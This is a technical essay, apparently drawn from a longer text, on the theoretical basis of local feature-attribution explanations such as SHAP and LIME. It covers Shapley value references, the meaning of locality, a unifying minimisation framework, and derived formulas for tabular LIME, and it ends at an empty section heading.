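# The theoretical justification for local explanations of black-box models

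## Feature attributions and the two meanings of "local"

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model made a single prediction, such as why it gave one loan applicant a low score, rather than of how it scores applicants in general. Demand for such explanations grew with neural networks, boosted trees and other models that often predict better than a simple regression but that nobody can understand by reading their parameters. Such models now help determine who gets a loan, a graduate place or a job interview. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes algorithms that run on the finished model as currently the most prominent way to get an explanation.

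Many of these algorithms treat the model as a black box, meaning a function f that takes the features of a case and returns a number, and that anyone can query without looking inside. The instance x is the case whose prediction needs explaining. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, both return a feature attribution, which is one number per feature, meant to measure how much that feature matters for the prediction at x. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes the intuition behind both methods as appealing but the exact quantities they estimate as still obscure, ten years after LIME appeared.

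### A hiring model with two features

Suppose a moving company scores job applicants on two yes-or-no features: whether they are male and whether they lift well. A score of 1 means "hire". In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) work through two possible models. The men-only model recommends every man and no woman. The strong-men model recommends only men who lift well.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Men-only model | Strong-men model |
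|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, poor lifter | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, good lifter | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Man, poor lifter | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Man, good lifter | 50% | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the instance is a man who lifts well, to whom both models give a 1. An additive attribution splits that score into a baseline, usually the model's average output, plus one number for each feature. The men-only model's average is 0.9, which leaves 0.1 to divide between sex and lifting. One prominent definition gives half of that 0.1 to lifting, although it seems obvious that sex should get all of it.

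*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, showed that six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of this additive form. It proposed using a rule from game theory to determine each feature's share.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among people who contributed unequally. One person's contribution depends on who has gone before. The lecture slides *Explanation Models* give the example of players who take turns carrying a chunk of wood along a path. If each gets credit for the distance covered, whoever has the steepest stretch gets too little credit. Shapley therefore averages each player's contribution over every possible order of turns. The same method can explain a prediction if we treat the features as the players and the model's output as the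 distance.

Let m be the number of features. A coalition S is the set of features kept at their values in x while the others take replacement values. The value function v(S) is the model's expected output in that situation. The Shapley value of feature j is then

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out j. The right-hand bracket is the change in expected output when j joins S. The left-hand bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before j.

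Most models cannot return an output for an incomplete input, so absent features need replacement values. These values come from a reference distribution, which the formula does not specify. A marginal reference draws the absent features from the data as a whole, regardless of the kept features' values. A conditional reference draws them only from cases that share those values. With either reference, v of the full set of features is f(x), and v of the empty set is the average output over the population.

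In the hiring example, v for the men-only model is 0.9 with no features kept, and 1 with sex kept or with both features kept. The two references give different values only when lifting alone is kept. Every good lifter in the data is a man, so the conditional reference gives 1. The marginal reference draws the applicant's sex from the whole population, which is nine-tenths male, so it gives 0.9. Each feature's score is the average of what it adds in the two orderings. Under the conditional reference, lifting adds 0.1 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it scores 0.05, the same as sex. Under the marginal reference, lifting scores 0 and sex scores 0.1.

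Merrick and Taly point out that the conditional answer looks bad from a fairness standpoint, because it makes a model that discriminates purely by sex appear to rely just as much on lifting. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal reference on causal grounds. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To find the effect of some inputs, one should therefore set them by hand and leave the rest at their natural distribution, as the marginal reference does.

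The table also shows a problem with the marginal calculation. It gets 0.9 by fixing lifting at "good" and sometimes drawing "woman", a combination that no applicant in the data has. This is harmless here because the rule for such applicants is known, but a trained model may return almost anything for a combination absent from its training data. For that reason, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, developed ways to estimate the conditional version and warned that treating dependent features as independent can give very wrong explanations.

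Much of this dispute is about what the scores should measure. If they should show which inputs f uses, the marginal reference is the better choice, though the reservation about unrealistic inputs still applies. If they should show what a feature's value reveals about the likely output, including through its correlations with other features, the conditional reference is right and the 0.05 for lifting is not a mistake. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional reference but estimated it with the marginal one by assuming independent features, in which case the two coincide. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) report in *shapr* that almost all of the available packages compute only the marginal version.

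### Four axioms, and what they leave open

The standard argument for Shapley values is that no other rule satisfies all four of these axioms. Under the dummy axiom, a feature that never changes v when it joins a coalition scores zero. Under symmetry, two features that always change v by the same amount score the same. Under efficiency, also called completeness, the scores sum to v of the full set minus v of the empty set, which is f(x) minus the average output under the reference distribution. Under linearity, if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

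These are reasonable demands. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, treat efficiency as part of framing the problem, since the aim is to apportion an entire difference. But the axioms constrain the scores relative to v, while a user cares about f. The men-only model does not use lifting, but lifting changes v under the conditional reference, so it scores 0.05 without violating the dummy axiom.

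Symmetry has the same gap, this time with the marginal reference. The strong-men model treats its two features identically, and the instance has a 1 in both, but the marginal Shapley values are 0.05 for sex and 0.45 for lifting. Nearly all applicants are men and only half lift well, so being male does little to distinguish this applicant from the others. Janzing and colleagues do not consider this kind of result a defect, because a value further from its mean contributes more to an output's distance from the mean. That seems right, since the scores divide up exactly that distance.

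The scores describe the applicant pool as well as the model. Merrick and Taly repeat the calculation with all four kinds of applicant equally common, and both features now score 0.375, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that because there are many possible value functions, the uniqueness result is meaningless as a reason to prefer any one method. The theorem still picks out a single rule once somebody has fixed the value function v, but the choice of v needs its own defence. Merrick and Taly suggest a possible defence. They interpret an attribution as a contrast between the instance and a reference population, so the population should be the one that the user wants to compare the instance with.

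### How SHAP and LIME produce their scores

An exact calculation needs v for all 2^m coalitions, which is over a billion for thirty features. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) therefore relies on approximations. The general-purpose one, Kernel SHAP, samples coalitions. For each, it keeps the chosen features at their values in x, fills in the others from rows of a background dataset, and averages the model's outputs to estimate v(S). It then fits a weighted linear regression of these estimates on indicators for which features were present. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values when the regression includes all coalitions. The background dataset is part of the definition because, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains, changing it changes the distribution that the method approximates.

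*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) a year earlier. LIME generates altered versions of x, queries the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions that count as close to x. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can check the list against medical knowledge. A separate section covers what "close to x" means for tabular data.

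### Two meanings of "local"

Researchers call both methods local, but they use the word for two different things.

In the per-input meaning, an explanation is local if it concerns one prediction. Jullum and colleagues define a local explanation as one that explains a model's output for a single set of feature values. A global explanation instead ranks features by their importance across all of the model's predictions.

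In the nearby-behaviour meaning, an explanation is local if it describes how f behaves around x. Ribeiro and colleagues used this meaning when they required an explanation to match the model's behaviour "in the vicinity of the instance being predicted". *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally defines a local explanation at x as a simple model that has low error on all points within r of x, for a chosen distance and radius r.

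The two meanings of "local" are easy to confuse, and the original SHAP paper nearly confuses them. Lundberg and Lee say that local methods explain a prediction from a single input x and are meant to match the model f on inputs close to x. But they measure closeness by which features are present or absent, so an applicant whose income has been replaced with a millionaire's still counts as close to the original applicant, because only one feature has changed.

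SHAP is local in the per-input meaning because each instance gets its own scores, which add up to that instance's prediction minus the average prediction. But the scores come from comparing the instance, x, with individuals from the whole population, with no preference for those who resemble it. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works for the marginal Shapley value of feature j. We pick a random individual from the population and set a random selection of that individual's other features to their values in x. We then set feature j to its value in x as well and record how much this last step changes the output. The score is the average change over many such draws.

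A conditional reference also does not make SHAP local in the sense of describing the model's behaviour near the input. It conditions only on the features kept in the coalition, so the empty coalition still averages over the whole population. When the features are independent, the conditional reference is the same as the marginal one.

In an example from Aas and colleagues, f(x) is the probability that a certain driver crashes. The Shapley values sum to the difference between this probability and the average for all licensed drivers. One could instead compare the driver with similar drivers, and for a nineteen-year-old the two averages may differ greatly. Neither comparison is wrong, and someone who asks why this driver pays more for insurance than most people needs the one with all drivers. But the same scores can mislead a reader who uses them to predict what would happen if the driver's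 circumstances changed a little. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern in medicine, where scores that reflect average effects can mislead doctors about a subgroup of patients whom the same factors affect differently.

### A function to test them on

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues built a small function on which the two meanings come apart. It has two features and a jump:

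f(x) = 2x₂² if x₁ > 0, and f(x) = −x₂² if x₁ ≤ 0.

The features are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, so the choice between marginal and conditional references makes no difference. The instance is x = (x₁, 2), where x₁ can vary. The output is 8 when x₁ is positive and −4 otherwise.

Feature 1 acts only as a switch at x₁ = 0. At x₁ = 0.05, a small decrease in x₁ changes the output from 8 to −4. At x₁ = 2, the same decrease has no effect, and x₁ would have to fall by two standard deviations before the output changed. Anyone who wants to know how f behaves near the instance would therefore expect feature 1 to matter a lot close to x₁ = 0 and less and less further away, as Ghalebikesabi and colleagues state. This expectation depends on "near" having some definite width, because f is flat in x₁ on either side of the jump, so its slope is zero at both 0.05 and 2.

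The per-input meaning gives no reason to expect the same pattern. The sign of x₁ decides which formula applies, whether x₁ is 0.05 or 2. Someone who only wants to know why the output is 8 rather than the much lower population average could reasonably give feature 1 the same score at both inputs.

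## What a theory of local explanation must supply

Nobody can settle whether feature 1 deserves the same score at x₁ = 0.05 and at x₁ = 2 by reading the code of LIME or SHAP. It depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A theory of local explanation has to supply that, and three more things besides:

1. A target: the quantity that the method is meant to compute, described without mentioning the method.
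2. A neighbourhood: which inputs count as near x, and how much each of them counts.
3. A guarantee: a proof that the method's output approaches the target as the method makes more queries to the model.
4. A reading: what someone who sees the number may conclude from it.

An opinion poll has all four. Its target is the share of a town's voters who support a proposal, and the town's voters correspond to the neighbourhood. The share in a random sample approaches the true share as the sample grows. A reader may draw conclusions about support in that town today, but not about support in the next town or next year.

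### What goes wrong without them

The Shapley formula defines the correct SHAP values independently of Kernel SHAP, the algorithm that estimates them. If Kernel SHAP returns 0.2 where the formula gives 0.05, Kernel SHAP is wrong. LIME has no such standard, because its inventors, Ribeiro and colleagues, never said which features would be the correct ones to highlight. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) use LIME as their example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, where they complain that many popular methods are "purely algorithmically defined", so that the method defines the problem it solves.

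Without a defined target, we also cannot check whether a method's answers are correct, as *Statistics and explainability* (2024) points out. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, describes a test on a photograph of a bird. LIME gives high scores to the bird's body, but when an evaluator blanks out the body, the model still predicts a bird. Akhavan Rahnama argues that the model, rather than LIME, may be at fault, because its predictions for damaged pictures are unreliable. This question of fault arises only because nobody has defined what the scores should measure. If they should measure how the output responds to blanking, LIME is wrong, because the model's actual output is what the scores are supposed to describe, but if they should identify what makes the picture a bird, the evaluator ran the wrong test.

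Choosing the neighbourhood raises a similar problem. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite LIME's neighbourhood as a setting that users must choose although nobody has said what it controls. Among the 34 researchers and practitioners in their survey, 26.5% had found it unclear how to set a method's parameters. Measuring distance does little to settle whether a loan applicant who earns €2,000 more is nearer to the original applicant than one who is three years older. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call locality a modelling assumption about which altered inputs should stand in for nearby alternatives. They mention MAPLE, which uses decision trees to weight the training cases, so that two applicants count as near if the trees group them together, however much their incomes differ.

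Kernel SHAP has a guarantee, provided that the regression covers every coalition. LIME users have less assurance. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) note in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that they know of no LIME implementation that holds back some of the altered inputs to test the surrogate. The surrogate may therefore overfit a small sample.

A theory of local explanation must say how to interpret an explanation. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations with p-values. A p-value has a correct interpretation, yet scientists often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Most attributions have no agreed interpretation. Users have taken a zero score to mean that a feature is irrelevant, or a zero score for race to mean that the model is fair, but neither conclusion follows. Bordt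 and colleagues contrast this with counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different prediction. It is clear which question a counterfactual explanation answers, and that the answer applies only to that input.

Even a perfect description of f can mislead someone who wants to know about the world. Haufe and colleagues imagine a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model uses age to correct for this variation. In their simplest version, the model predicts y from two features, x₂ and x₁ = y − x₂, where x₂ is unrelated to y. The best model is f(x) = x₁ + x₂. Any accurate local fit gives x₂ a weight of 1, although x₂ on its own carries no information about y. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

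The weight of 1 correctly describes how the output changes if someone edits x₂ and leaves x₁ alone. But when x₂ rises in the world, x₁ falls by the same amount and the output stays the same, so the weight is wrong about the effect of that change. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents PatternLocal, a method that corrects for this by transforming the weights of a fitted local linear surrogate to reduce the influence of suppressors. On the XAI-TRIS benchmark, PatternLocal gave fewer false positives than other methods.

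Haufe and colleagues go further, holding that a feature with a non-zero score must be statistically associated with the outcome if explanations are to serve their usual purposes, from checking models to scientific discovery. This seems right for discovery but too strong for checking models, since an auditor who asks whether editing one field would change an applicant's score wants to know about the model f, whether or not that field is a suppressor.

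### A definition with blanks in it

Written out in full, the definition in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* shows how far a formal statement can get. It starts from a class of candidate models T, an error measure L(T, f, A) for how badly T imitates f on a region A, and a complexity measure Ω(T), such as the number of rules or non-zero weights. B_r(x) is the ball of all inputs within distance r of x. A model T is then a local explanation of f at x if

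L(T, f, B_r(x)) ≤ inf L(T′, f, B_r(x)) + ε and Ω(T) ≤ κ

where the infimum is the lowest error that models T′ in the class can approach, ε is a tolerance and κ is a limit on complexity.

This definition outlines a target but gives no algorithm, so there is not yet a procedure to prove guarantees about. The user must still choose the distance, r, ε, κ and L, and these choices largely determine which explanations meet the definition. If L is an average error, the user must also decide whether to weight all points in the ball equally or give more weight to common kinds of input. The definition also only partly settles how to interpret an explanation. Low error on the ball would let someone predict f nearby, but it would not tell them what any single coefficient means.

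The inequality also defines "low" only relative to other models in T's class, so a bad fit still qualifies if no candidate does better. For the jump function at x = (0.05, 2) with r = 0.1, the ball contains points on both sides of the jump, with outputs close to 8 and close to −4. A linear model is continuous, so near the boundary it must miss one of these values by at least 6. The best linear model still counts as a local explanation, as long as κ allows it. An absolute limit on the error would fix this. Some inputs would then have no linear explanation at that radius, which seems better than having a false one.

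### Algorithms first, definitions later

Much of the literature falls short of the four requirements because the methods began from different goals. Han and colleagues describe some methods as attempts to approximate f, some as applications of game theory and some as ways to get clean pictures of what matters in an image. In many cases the inventors published a procedure and other people later worked out what it computes. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues write that a theoretical understanding of explanations of local behaviour is "often lacking". They cite Garreau and von Luxburg's *Looking deeper into LIME* (2020), which derived closed-form results on LIME four years after LIME appeared.

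Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model, and only 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. The researchers used a language model to classify the papers, and its labels matched theirs on 88% of 25 spot checks. The percentages are therefore rough, but the gap between 77% and 11% is too wide for such errors to matter much. The bigger limitation is that only 18% of the papers dealt with feature attribution, so the figures describe explainability research more broadly.

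Since 2024 several groups have called for formal problem definitions, but their proposals differ. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to learn what information users need, formalize that as a problem, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers. Bordt and colleagues would ask which specific question each method can answer. They doubt that benchmarks can help with this, since nobody would benchmark the mean against the median to see which better "explains" a distribution. The field of formal explainability, which *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) dates to 2018 or 2019, has gone furthest. Its definitions are written in logic, and users can certify the results it computes.

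Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider two objections to putting foundations first. One is that new methods can help people now, while foundations may take years. The other is that deep learning practice advanced well before the theory did, without much harm. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in predictive performance, and explainability has none. This reply is convincing for local attributions, because progress on them can't be scored without a defined target.

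They have a harder time accounting for the evidence that explanations are useful. In their own survey, 76.5% of respondents said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly. They warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier work found people enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can formally prove that a formal definition captures what its users wanted. That is a reason to consult the users, who can at least object to a definition if it is written down.

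### Eight methods as one minimisation

Han and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to give existing methods a common target. They define a local function approximation of f around x as

g* = argmin E[ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ]

where the minimum is over a class G of simple models g, and the expectation is over random noise ξ from a distribution Z. Adding ξ to x, or multiplying x by it, produces an altered input. The loss ℓ measures how far g is from f there. A loss is valid if its expectation is zero exactly when f and g agree on every altered input. Whoever specifies G, Z, ℓ and the way of combining x with ξ has specified an explanation method.

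When G is the set of linear models, eight known methods fit this scheme. Some use squared error, the squared difference between the outputs of f and g. Others use gradient matching, the squared difference between their slopes, which ignores any constant offset. The last column shows what each method returns when f is linear, f(x) = w·x.

| Method | Altered inputs | Loss | Result for linear f |
|---|---|---|---|
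| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | Squared error | Weights |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching | Weights |
| Vanilla Gradients | x plus Gaussian noise of vanishing width | Gradient matching | Weights |
| Integrated Gradients | x times a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching | Weights × input |
| Gradient × Input | x times a random number approaching 1 | Gradient matching | Weights × input |
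| LIME | x with some features set to zero, weighted by an exponential kernel | Squared error | Weights × input |
| Kernel SHAP | x with some features set to zero, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared error | Weights × input |
| Occlusion | x with one feature set to zero | Squared error on the change in output | Weights × input |

SmoothGrad shows how the reduction works. It averages the slope of f over noisy copies of x. A linear model has the same slope w everywhere, so gradient matching looks for the w with the smallest average squared distance to the slopes of f at the noisy copies. That w is the mean of those slopes, which is what SmoothGrad returns. C-LIME fits a linear model by least squares to the outputs of f at noisy copies, without using slopes. Yet by Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian noise, its weights approach the same mean slope as the number of copies grows. A theory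 of local explanation should deliver results like this, which show that two quite different procedures estimate the same quantity.

Some popular explanation methods cannot be treated as approximations of the function a model computes. DeepLIFT, for example, can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

### No linear model fits everywhere

Han and colleagues use this framework to derive what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any model in G achieves over the whole input space. If an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε everywhere in one neighbourhood of x, there is always another neighbourhood of x in which its worst loss is at least d(f, G).

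To prove this, let x_adv be the input where g* has its highest loss, and let the new neighbourhood consist of random points on the straight line from x to x_adv. The highest loss there is the loss at x_adv, which is the highest loss of g* anywhere. That loss is at least d(f, G), because d(f, G) is the lowest worst-case loss of any model in the class.

Near x = (2, 2), the linear model g(x) = 8x₂ − 8 matches the jump function f almost exactly. At (−1, 2), however, g gives 8 and f gives −4.

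Han and colleagues rightly conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without specifying a neighbourhood. But their theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second "neighbourhood" may stretch across the entire input space, so the proof shows only that each simple model fails somewhere if none succeeds everywhere. It does not show that two small neighbourhoods of x require different explanations, or help in choosing between them. If f is in G, then d(f, G) is zero and the theorem is vacuous.

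### Weights, or weights times inputs

Han and colleagues propose a test for that last case, called model recovery. If the black-box model f belongs to G, the class of simple models, then the method should return f itself for some choice of noise. When f is linear and the features are continuous, the three methods that add noise to x pass. The other five fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value.

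Two correct explanations of the same prediction can rank features in opposite orders. Let f(x) = 2x₁ + 0.1x₂ and x = (1, 100). The weights are 2 and 0.1, which rank feature 1 first. The weights times the inputs are 2 and 10, which rank feature 2 first. The weights show how a small change in each feature would affect the output, while the products split the output of 12 into a contribution from each feature.

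Model recovery therefore presupposes that the user wants to know how f behaves. Someone who wants an additive attribution of f(x) has no reason to count the products as a failure. Han and colleagues trace the failure to the loss, in which the five methods feed g the noise ξ instead of the altered input. If g received the altered input, the methods would return the weights.

On/off methods evaluate f only with each feature fully on or fully off, a deeper problem that this repair does not solve. Suppose f(x) = sin(πx), with a single feature, and x = 1. Switching the feature off gives sin(0) = 0 and leaving it on gives sin(π) = 0, so f looks constant, and no regression on those two outputs can recover how it varies between x = 0 and x = 1.

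Han and colleagues checked their results on two datasets. One, from the World Health Organization (WHO), has 2,938 observations of countries from 2000 to 2015, with 20 features for predicting life expectancy. The other, HELOC, has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with 24 features for predicting whether the applicant kept up with payments. They trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks on each dataset, and explained 100 random test cases.

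The two experiments mainly confirm the algebra. In the first, standard implementations of seven methods gave nearly the same explanations as the corresponding minimisations. In the second, with linear regression on the WHO data, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients returned the model's weights, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input returned the weights times the inputs. The HELOC results were similar.

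In the third test, the researchers perturbed the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. A good method should rank features low only if perturbing them has little effect on the output. When the researchers set the features to zero, the five methods that return weights times inputs did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. The choice of perturbation therefore largely determines which method does best on such a benchmark.

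### Is an on/off mask a neighbourhood?

Han and colleagues call all eight methods local. For Kernel SHAP, this settles very little about nearby inputs. Consider the jump function once more, at x = (x₁, 2) with x₁ positive, and set absent features to zero as they do. Kernel SHAP then makes four queries:

| Features kept | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Feature 1 | (x₁, 0) | 0 |
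| Feature 2 | (0, 2) | −4 |
| Both | (x₁, 2) | 8 |

Feature 1 adds 0 when it comes first and 12 when it comes second, so it scores 6. Feature 2 scores 2. These scores are the same for x₁ = 0.05, x₁ = 2 and x₁ = 100. At x₁ = 0.05, one of the queries happens to be close to x, on the other side of the jump. At x₁ = 2, every query other than x itself is at least two units away. A reader who sees only the score of 6 cannot tell these cases apart.

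The word "local" applies here only because Han and colleagues, like Lundberg and Lee, measure closeness by which features are switched off. In the WHO experiment, the researchers rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so switching a feature off gave the country roughly the lowest value in the data for that feature.

Han and colleagues partly concede the point. They require f and g to take the same inputs, and they say that using a model of on/off inputs to approximate an f with continuous inputs, as LIME does, is "not true function approximation". By that standard, Kernel SHAP on continuous features does not qualify either. The minimisation can be done with other replacement values, though. If they came from inputs near x, the same regression over coalitions would at least query the model near x.

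### Why explanations disagree

Practitioners encounter such differences in their work. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

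The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants with seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in negatively correlated orders. Vanilla Gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients with Gradient × Input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair gives weights and the second gives weights multiplied by inputs, so some of the conflict comes from using one name for two different quantities. Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression. This also fits the framework, because the choice of neighbourhood matters too when the function is curved.

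In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*GRANITE* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. It attributes disagreement to how methods divide up feature interactions and handle correlated features, and it splits the input space into regions where these differences have little effect. Sarpong and Commey take the stricter view that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution, and that it otherwise reflects those choices.

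This is a sound warning against asking which method is "right", but it goes too far. At (2, 2), the jump function has a slope of zero in feature 1, while the on/off calculation gives feature 1 a score of 6. If f were linear, that score would equal the slope times the input, which is zero. The two methods differ in almost every choice on Sarpong and Commey's list, yet their disagreement proves that f is not linear.

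## What LIME measures on tabular data

LIME's inventors never defined its target, but *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives what the default code for tabular data computes. Unlike the version in Han and colleagues' framework, this code sorts each feature's values into bins.

### The algorithm

Let x have m continuous features. Tabular LIME then takes six steps:

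1. It cuts each feature's range into p bins that hold equal shares of a training set. By default p is 4, so the bins are quartiles.
2. To create a sample z, it picks one bin for each feature, with equal probability and independently of the other features.
3. It draws a value inside each chosen bin from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. The training data in that bin supply the distribution's mean and variance parameters.
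4. It codes z as a row of m ones and zeros. A one means that z and x fall into the same bin for that feature.
5. It queries f at z and gives the output the weight exp(−k/(2σ²)), where k is the number of zeros in the code and σ is the bandwidth, by default √(0.75m).
6. After 5,000 samples, it fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from the codes, using weighted least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients are the scores.

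The user therefore sees ranges of values, not just feature names. For a model of Boston house prices, LIME may report that a low share of lower-status residents raised the prediction. Garreau and von Luxburg think these readable ranges explain much of LIME's popularity.

### A difference between two averages

Their main theorem assumes that f is bounded, that x lies within the range of the bins, and that the regression has no penalty. As the number of samples grows, the coefficients then approach fixed values, for which the theorem gives a formula. The formula simplifies to

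βⱼ = E[ f(z) | zⱼ is in x's bin ] − E[ f(z) | zⱼ is in another bin ]

where both averages use the weights from step 5. The result is this simple because LIME draws the features independently and the weight is a product of one factor per feature. The ones and zeros therefore remain independent after weighting, and a regression on independent yes-or-no variables returns differences between averages.

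Suppose feature j is income and a loan applicant is in the top quarter. The coefficient for income is how much higher the model scores artificial applicants from the top quarter than those from the other three, while all their other features vary too. The theorem guarantees that LIME approaches this difference. The number of samples the proof requires rises steeply as the bandwidth shrinks. At the default settings, though, the predicted values matched the results of 100 runs on linear models with 10 and 20 features, and the penalty made no visible difference.

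The formula also gives LIME two attractive properties. First, the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so an analysis of single trees extends to random forests. Second, a feature that f does not use gets a coefficient of zero, however complicated f is. Marginal Shapley values also have the second property, and both methods rely on unrealistic inputs. Amoukou and Brunel object that f may not behave on such inputs as it does on real data.

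### Coefficients that vanish or change sign

If f is linear, with slope aⱼ in feature j, the formula reduces to

βⱼ = aⱼ × (average of zⱼ in x's bin − average of zⱼ in the other bins)

The coefficient is proportional to the partial derivative aⱼ, as one would hope. But the factor in brackets, which depends on the bins and not on the bandwidth, can be zero or negative.

Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10, has a slope of 3, and equals 1 in x. With four bins, the bin averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The value 1 falls into the third bin, and the other three average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3 × 3.33 = 10. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The value 1 falls into the middle bin, and the other four average 0, so the coefficient is 0 whatever the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg made this comparison on a linear model with ten features, and going from four bins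 to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

With four bins, moving the value from 1 to −1 changes the coefficient from 10 to −10, although the slope is 3 at both points. The negative sign makes sense as a comparison between bins, because the model's outputs in the second-lowest quarter are below its average output elsewhere. But anyone who takes it to mean that the output falls as the feature rises will be wrong.

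The bandwidth can also reduce a feature's coefficient to zero in the simplified LIME of *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), where the training data are normally distributed and the weights fall with the Euclidean distance between z and x. For linear f, the coefficients are again proportional to the partial derivatives, but the factor depends on the bandwidth as well as the bins. The experiments used f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight other features that f ignores. At σ = 1, the first two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although f is equally steep in both features. At σ = 0.53, the second coefficient was zero.

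This happens because the weights concentrate each feature's samples around a point between the data's mean and x's value, and the bandwidth determines where that point lies. If that point is the midpoint of x's bin, the samples inside the bin have the same average as those outside, so the difference is zero.

The default weights rule out this kind of cancellation for linear models, but not for others. When Garreau and von Luxburg varied LIME's bandwidth while explaining a kernel regression on wine data, one coefficient changed sign. They recommend a large bandwidth, which avoids most of this erratic behaviour but makes all samples count almost equally. Amoukou and Brunel point out that users have no good way to tune the bandwidth, since nobody knows the true local importance of a feature in a real application.

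### Trees and jumps

A decision tree divides the input space into boxes and gives a constant output within each. The explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so it is enough to study a model that is 1 inside a single box and 0 elsewhere. Garreau and von Luxburg show that if x shares the box's bin for feature j, the coefficient of j is positive. This coefficient is multiplied by exp(−1/(2σ²)) for each feature in which x and the box fall into different bins, regardless of how far apart those bins are.

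Suppose two features are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and f is 1 only in the box where both exceed 5. At (7, 7), inside the box, the formula gives feature 1 a coefficient of 0.32. At (7, −7), the box is 12 units away, and changing feature 1 alone cannot alter the output. Yet feature 1 gets a coefficient of 0.23, because samples in its top bin sometimes land in the box. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same artefact in a tree they had fitted to data, and consider it undesirable. They expect it to be less visible with many features, since fewer inputs then line up with any given box.

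The formula also predicts LIME's scores for the jump function, which equals 2x₂² for positive x₁ and −x₂² otherwise. With four bins, the middle boundary lies at the median of x₁, which is zero. Let M be the weighted average of x₂² over the samples. If x₁ is positive, the average output in its bin is 2M. The other three bins average 2M, −M and −M, so their overall average is 0. Feature 1 therefore scores 2M whether x₁ is 0.05 or 2, and −2M for every negative x₁. In simulations by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, LIME did give feature 1 a score of the same size however far x₁ was from the jump.

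### How local is it?

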